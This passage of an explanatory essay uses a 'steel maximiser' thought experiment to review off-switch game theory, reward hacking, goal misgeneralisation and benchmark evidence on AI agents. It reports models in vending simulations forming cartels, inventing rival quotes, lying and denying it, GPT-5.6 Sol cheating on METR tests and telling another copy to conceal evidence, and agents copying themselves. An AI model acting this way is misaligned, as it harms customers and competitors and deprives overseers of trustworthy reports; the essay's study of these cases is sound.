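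In this example, if officials sometimes err, the computer defers to them only when its confidence is below about 97.4 per cent. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare such a machine to a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible for the car to give the child an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any pattern of beliefs and human error, since the original model assumes bell curves, which are rarely realistic. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) has the person describe their preferences first, as people do when they train a system. It reaches a similar conclusion, that if people are not perfectly rational, a machine will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

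Critics object that deference ends once the computer has learned enough. The table supports this, but whether it matters depends on what the computer has learned. A computer that was 99 per cent sure and right 99 per cent of the time would seldom need stopping. The danger is a computer that becomes sure of the wrong thing. Suppose its engineers let it consider only two possibilities, that the ministry wants rails or that it wants girders. It will ask which, and once it knows, it will be as certain about steel as the original computer and, like the original, will give no weight to bread.

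*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives two reasons why an uncertain AI might not defer. One is this kind of failure, since the AI can't be sure that it will learn people's actual preferences. The other is that it might not value learning at all. The theorem relies on the principle that free information never hurts, which holds for an agent that maximises expected score but can fail for agents that make decisions in other ways.

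Engineers can't solve the problem by making the computer as unsure as possible about what people want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that a machine with more doubt than its evidence supports is less useful, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from, which is enormous for a computer running an economy. They also point out that the machine in their game can learn what people want only through the off switch. If it had other sources of information, it might disable the switch, learn what it needed, and then decide for itself.

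The theorem assumes that the person knows everything the machine knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption and give an example in which an assistant has asked another agent for code to delete some files. The code works on either an old or a new operating system. The assistant has checked which one the code suits, and the person knows which one the computer has. Each combination is equally likely, with these payoffs for running the code:

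| Operating system | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 3 | −5 |
| New | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks before running code, a person with the old system says no, because running it has an average payoff of −1, and a person with the new system says yes, because the average is 2. The overall average is then 1. If the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the overall average rises to 1.75. Both therefore do better when the assistant sometimes acts without asking, even though the person is perfectly rational and shares its goal.

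Garber and colleagues also prove that an assistant never needs to defer if it already has all the information the person has. Surprisingly, they find cases in which a machine defers less when the person is better informed. A steel computer that had learned the ministry's wishes and read every meter in the country would gain nothing by asking permission unless the officials still had information it lacked.

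## Whether real AI systems behave like steel maximisers

The steel computer's engineers wrote down an objective and built a machine to maximise it. Companies instead train today's leading AI systems, and how a trained system responds to an order depends on many things besides the order.

### How training shapes a language model

A language model is a network with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Given a text, it assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. In pre-training, developers run it over an enormous amount of text and penalise it by −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. The penalty is 0.69 if p is 0.5 and 0.11 if p is 0.9. The training procedure adjusts every parameter slightly to lower the average penalty. To predict well, a model must learn a lot about what people mean, since the text includes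 orders, replies to orders and complaints about people who took orders too literally. But a model with only this training will continue a minister's speech about steel as readily as a striker's leaflet against it.

Developers then train the model on judgements of its answers. *Cultivating Machine Intelligence* (2026) describes the usual sequence as next-word prediction followed by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people are the judges. *SciFi-Benchmark* (Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani, 2025) explains that in constitutional AI, a model criticises and rewrites answers according to a written list of principles, and developers use the results in place of human preferences. For programming, they can check whether the code passes a set of tests.

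In its simplest form, reinforcement learning changes the parameters θ after each answer by

θ ← θ + η(R − b) × ∇ log π(answer | prompt),

where π is the probability the model gave to its answer, R is the reward, b is the average reward and η is a small step size. The symbol ∇ stands for the direction in which to move the parameters to make that answer more likely. Answers that score above average become more common and the rest become rarer. The formula contains nothing about how an answer earned its score.

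Researchers call it reward hacking when a model scores well on the measure used in training or testing without doing the intended task. Training risks teaching a model to do this mainly on tasks that it can seldom do properly. Suppose a model solves a programming task honestly in 50 attempts out of 100, and passes in one more by writing code that recognises the tests and prints the expected results. About 2 per cent of the rewarded attempts are then cheats. On a much harder task, it might solve the problem once and cheat once, so half of the rewarded attempts would be cheats.

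### What an order does to a trained model

The ministry's order became the function that the steel computer maximised, but an order to a language model is more text for it to continue. The order doesn't change the model's parameters, which were set in training and determine what text is likely to follow. A model told to make as much steel as possible would therefore still tend to explain itself and try to satisfy the person it was talking to.

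Some of those habits can keep a model from carrying out the order. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes how the company let its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small automated shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic told the model to generate profits and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The shop lost money at first, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). Staff goaded the model into steep discounts, and it claimed to be a human in a blue blazer. A later kiosk in the offices of the *Wall Street Journal* started with $1,000 and went broke through purchases that included a PlayStation 5 and a live fish.

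Andon Labs, which set up the shop with Anthropic, had the same trouble elsewhere. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) found that the company's vending agents regularly put pleasing customers ahead of profit, and that none had made a meaningful profit despite frequent help from staff. One customer asked an agent to include a trust score and a business score in every message. The agent then seemed to prioritise raising those scores over making money, so the customer had given it a new proxy in the middle of a conversation.

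These agents were bad at business, but that alone doesn't show they weren't maximising profit, since an incompetent maximiser would lose money too. However, they lost much of the money by being agreeable, as one would expect from models trained on human approval. *Cultivating Machine Intelligence* lists sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users instead of giving them accurate information, among the systematic failures of models trained with RLHF.

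### Reward and goals

Alex Turner, whose theorem about shutdown came up earlier, argued in a 2022 essay called *Reward is not the optimization target* that a model rewarded for passing tests need not have reward as its goal. Reward is a number that the training procedure uses to adjust the network. The network need not represent that number, let alone choose actions to increase it. A model that earned reward for working code becomes more likely to write similar code. The habits behind this might amount to a concern for working code, for passing tests or for pleasing users, or they might not amount to any definite goal. On this account, training is unlikely to produce a system like Menezes's puzzle program, which sets its own score to infinity. Training reinforces only what a system has already tried, so a system that never edited its score while learning would not acquire the habit.

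Turner's argument is a good reason not to treat every trained system as a maximiser of its reward, but it is only partly reassuring because it leaves open what a system will pursue instead. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on a video game in which it earned its reward by reaching a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they put the coin somewhere else, the agent often ignored it and went to the end of the level, avoiding the obstacles as skilfully as before. Getting the coin and going right had earned the same reward during training, so nothing in the training distinguished the two goals.

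A ministry that trained its computer this way might get a machine that had learned to keep the furnaces full and went on filling them after the ministry asked for tractors. Better wording wouldn't help, because the machine would not be following the words, so some researchers consider this a harder problem than the crude order.

It is unclear whether training will produce a goal as strong and single-minded as the steel computer's. Training on short answers mostly reinforces habits specific to particular situations. When the reward comes only at the end of a long task, training favours whatever gets a system past a series of obstacles, and a persistent goal would do that well. Developers increasingly want systems that can do long tasks, so the evidence from short ones may soon be out of date.

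### Whether anyone would give the order

People often set a single target and leave the limits unsaid, because a human employee can supply them. Critics of the thought experiment object that nobody would tell a powerful machine only to make as much steel as possible, and they would be right if the order had to be a deliberate statement of everything the ministry valued. But Anthropic's shop had profit as its target, websites rank posts by engagement, and developers train programming models on test results. The training example is probably the most important, because a manager can withdraw a bad order the next morning, but a habit learned in training stays in the model's parameters.

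A target can also become crude by accident. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an automatic loop that kept rewriting an agent's instructions to improve its score from another language model. Part of the agent's job was to flag missing tax clauses. Because of a reversed label, the judge counted a correct flag as a false alarm, so the loop deleted the tax rules from the instructions, although the developers had never decided that tax compliance was worth nothing. The agent's score rose even though it did its job worse. In a one-off test, the faulty label would have produced one wrong mark, but the loop rewrote the agent's instructions to fit it.

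A defender of the objection can reply that profit targets operate inside firms with lawyers, regulators and customers who complain. Those checks catch many problems. They worked on the shop in Anthropic's office largely because anyone who disliked its decisions could overrule it, whereas the ministry in the story soon lost that ability.

### Asking a model about paperclips

Sermanet and colleagues tested a model on the paperclip story. They had a language model recall decisions made by machines in 824 works of science fiction and related books, describe each situation in general terms and write alternative decisions. For Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, the situation is an advanced AI that could turn all human resources, and all atoms, into paperclips. The possible decisions include carrying on regardless, asking its creators for clarification before continuing, and finding methods that harm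 nobody. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, given a constitution drawn from other stories, rejected both options that put paperclips above everything and accepted the five considerate ones, matching the human raters' choices.

Three people rated the full test's 264 answers to 51 questions. On the 189 answers where all three agreed, the model matched them 79.4 per cent of the time without a constitution and 95.8 per cent with the best one, a revised version of Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. Part of that gain may come from an easier question, since the model with a constitution had to say whether an answer broke the rules, while the model without one had to say whether it was desirable. The machines in the original stories matched the raters only 21.2 per cent of the time.

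Sermanet and colleagues draw on this to propose a "Paperclip Paradox", which holds that an AI that trivially misunderstands its instructions may be powerful in some narrow field but is unlikely to be powerful in general. They suggest that their data challenge Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. The evidence makes it look implausible that a brilliant machine would fail to notice that people don't want to become paperclips. It has less bearing on the steel computer, which understands what people want but doesn't care about it.

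Another of their results seems to favour the thesis. When they told the model without a constitution to reverse its understanding of good and bad, its agreement with the raters fell to 23.3 per cent. Random answers would have scored about 52 per cent, so the model was using its knowledge of which decisions people would approve of to pick the others. A single instruction was enough to cause this reversal, although a constitution of 128 detailed rules kept agreement at 92.3 per cent under the same instruction.

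The test elicits an opinion from the model but gives it nothing to control, as did Thorstad's question to GPT-4o about curing cancer. Sermanet and colleagues also acknowledge that the model had already learned the stories and that three raters are too few.

### Balancing several needs

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested two small language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, on four simple control tasks. In one, the model had to harvest a renewable resource without exhausting it. In another, it had to keep a single quantity near a target, as a body keeps its temperature, and in a third it had to do the same for several quantities. The last task had several goods with diminishing returns, much like the economy in which the score was √s + √f. The models saw the current numbers and their rewards in plain text at every step. Each task had 10 trials of 100 steps.

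The models often did well for many steps and clearly understood the task. Then some began to behave like the steel computer, either increasing a quantity that was supposed to stay near its target or pursuing one good and neglecting the others. *Notable runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, a forum post about the same work written with Shruti Datta Gupta, adds that some trials succeeded to the end, but that models that went wrong usually did not recover. The failures began while the models' context windows were still far from full.

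The models only partly resemble maximisers, because they failed to maximise the reward they were given. A maximiser of that reward would have kept the balance in these tasks, since the reward fell when a quantity overshot and grew slowly when the model piled up one good. Pihlakas and Kuriakose conclude that the models' effective objective drifts towards a single unbounded quantity. Pihlakas also raises the simpler possibility that the models are continuing a pattern, as language models tend to do. Once a model has chosen "increase A" six times, the text so far is one that usually continues with "increase A". The two explanations predict different behaviour if an experimenter hides or rewrites the earlier moves, so it should be possible to tell them apart.

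Most of the work took place at a hackathon in early 2025 and used models that were modest even then, so the results are weak evidence of how often current models would fail. They do show that a model can understand a balanced objective and still fail to act on it consistently over a hundred steps.

He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer*, looked for instrumental goals instead. They suspected that models trained directly by reinforcement learning, such as OpenAI's o1, would adopt such goals more readily than models trained mainly on human preferences, and they wrote a benchmark called InstrumentalEval to test this. In some cases, a model given the task of making money turned to copying itself. The researchers describe these experiments as initial, and the results are better evidence that a model can produce such plans than that it would carry them out.

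### Businesses with a single number to raise

The closest experiments to the steel order come from Andon Labs, which gives models a simulated vending business and scores them on how much money they make. In the first version, Backlund and Petersson's *Vending-Bench* (2025), a model could send emails, search for products and check its stock, while a second agent did physical jobs such as filling the machine. None of the models behaved like a dangerous maximiser. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model failed in some runs, often because it misread a delivery date or got stuck in a loop of irrelevant messages.

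The second version lasts a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who ask for refunds. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the only score is the final balance, averaged over five runs. The model is told to do whatever it takes to maximise that balance, an instruction about as close to the ministry's wording as a commercial test is likely to get.

By February 2026, models had become much better at running vending machines. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into just over $8,000 on average. In a competitive version with other models, Claude organised a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3, sent rivals to expensive suppliers and later denied having done so. Radio Royal's *This AI just passed the vending machine test* reports that when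 a rival ran short of Kit Kats, Claude raised its own price for them by 75 per cent.

Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that a later model, Claude Opus 4.8, still joined cartels, though less than its predecessors, and otherwise behaved much better. It also earned less. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) then reported a partial return to the old behaviour. Claude Fable 5 told a supplier about a cheaper competing offer that did not exist, and planned to make a competitor dependent on it for stock. In other simulations it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, against 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. With so few runs, a gap that large would occur by chance about one time in ten even if the two models were equally likely to form cartels. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 never accepted an invitation to collude.

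In the summer, Claude Opus 5 reached an average of $11,182 working alone. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that when Claude faced competitors, it invented rival quotes and broke 11 truces, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi. Over six competitive runs, Claude paid customers $8.54 in refunds. GPT-5.6 Sol won despite paying $655.

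That comparison shows that some of the misconduct was worth little. Opus 5 saved roughly $108 a run on refunds, or about 1 per cent of what it typically earned alone. In one run it reasoned, as the steel computer would, that ignoring refund requests would save money and carried no clear penalty. But Fable 5 colluded and lied more than its competitors and finished behind both of them. A competent maximiser breaks a rule only when that raises its score, so competent maximising can't explain all of this behaviour.

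The models may have known they were in a simulation, in which case their behaviour might not show how they would run a real business. Fable 5 remarked that it could skip a payment because the customers were part of the simulation anyway. The instruction to do whatever it takes also encourages ruthlessness, but so does the ministry's order, and the experiments are useful because they show which limits a model keeps when nobody mentions any.

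Fable 5 kept some limits, and refused to commit insurance fraud even when the testers tried to make it. *Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) argues that systems built on optimisation cannot treat a rule as absolute, only as one more weight to trade against others. Fable 5's price-fixing fits that description well. It called price-fixing unethical and illegal "even in a simulation", then pursued it later in the same run as "market stabilization". Its refusal to commit fraud fits less well, though a very large weight would look the same as an absolute rule until something outweighed it. Andon Labs speculates that Fable 5's limits depend on how easily others could detect an act rather than how much harm it does.

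TechRepublic cites a separate benchmark in which a plain instruction not to coerce anyone reduced the worst behaviour of every model tested. TechRepublic also advises companies to add several limits to any order to maximise profit, including bans on making false claims, coordinating prices and refusing valid refunds. Opus 5 had already done all three of these harmful things when the advice was written.

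### Cheating on tests

In June 2026, the evaluation organisation METR (2026) tried to measure how long a task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete. METR usually measures this by the 50 per cent time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. The result depended almost entirely on how METR treated attempts in which the model cheated. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows.

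| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | more than 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

METR does not regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. It detected more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic software. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another it used its intermediate submissions to learn about hidden tests. When METR left out the attempts that involved cheating, it had no data for several of its most informative long tasks. This roughly matches the earlier arithmetic, in which cheating makes up a larger share of successes as honest solutions become rarer,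 although METR's figures come from testing and not from training.

OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, but METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result. METR also cautions that the wording of tasks and prompts can affect how much a model cheats, so the figures for GPT-5.6 Sol can't be assumed to hold in ordinary use. In August, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) interpreted July's Hugging Face incident similarly. The OpenAI agents in that incident seem to have focused mainly on an automated scorer. It remains unknown whether particular training runs reinforced such behaviour, and The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside researchers to investigate.

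This is better evidence for the steel story than the vending machines are, because nobody told GPT-5.6 Sol to do whatever it took. It had ordinary tasks with rules, and it broke the rules to get the result. But a system that cheats on a programming test is pursuing a score within one task. METR found nothing like the steel computer, which pursues steel everywhere and for as long as it exists.

### From present systems to a superintelligence

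The two bodies of evidence are fairly easy to reconcile. Models usually give a sensible answer when asked what somebody means by an order. But several models that were given a long time to increase a number kept trying to increase it after this no longer served its purpose, sometimes while stating the rule they were about to break. The second finding bears more directly on the thought experiment, because the steel computer understands its order. The first mainly counts against a mistaken version in which the computer misunderstands the order.

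The behaviour of current AI systems is weak evidence about what a superintelligence would do, partly because these systems are still bad at running businesses. If they do not take over the economy in pursuit of profit, the most likely reason is that they can't. *AutoVend* (2026) gave five language-model agents a network of vending machines in which every restocking visit cost money, and four of them did worse than a simple rule-based program. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, models invent real businesses and compete to make the most profit. The models listed on its page have made a handful of sales and lost between $18 and $503 each. GPT-6 Astra leads Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* leaderboard with $15,515, but it made that money in a small simulated world.

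The misconduct is also poor evidence that real systems would behave like the steel maximiser. Breaking a truce with a simulated competitor has no real consequences. To get from there to the steel story, one has to assume that the system would keep the same goal outside the test, that it would see people as an obstacle to that goal, and that no other habit from its training would get in the way. If a model refuses to commit insurance fraud but fixes the price of water, its behaviour doesn't clearly show what it would do with control of a country's power stations.

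More tests of the same kind would be of limited help. If a model behaved well in each of 1,000 independent trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence. At that rate, a planning computer that made one decision a day for 30 years would fail about 33 times. This estimate assumes that the computer's decisions would resemble the tests, which they would not, because no test gives a model control of a real country.

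Good results may also become harder to interpret as models improve. METR was somewhat reassured by how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, because OpenAI's monitoring had picked up the incidents and worse tendencies would probably have shown up too. But in some of those incidents the model told another copy of itself to conceal evidence, and METR saw it reasoning about being evaluated. METR says it could become more worried if a later model shows far fewer faults, because training might have taught the model to avoid detection. Tests before release can't determine whether a model has improved or has learned to hide its faults. METR thinks that would take deep access to a developer's internal systems, which outside evaluators do not normally have.
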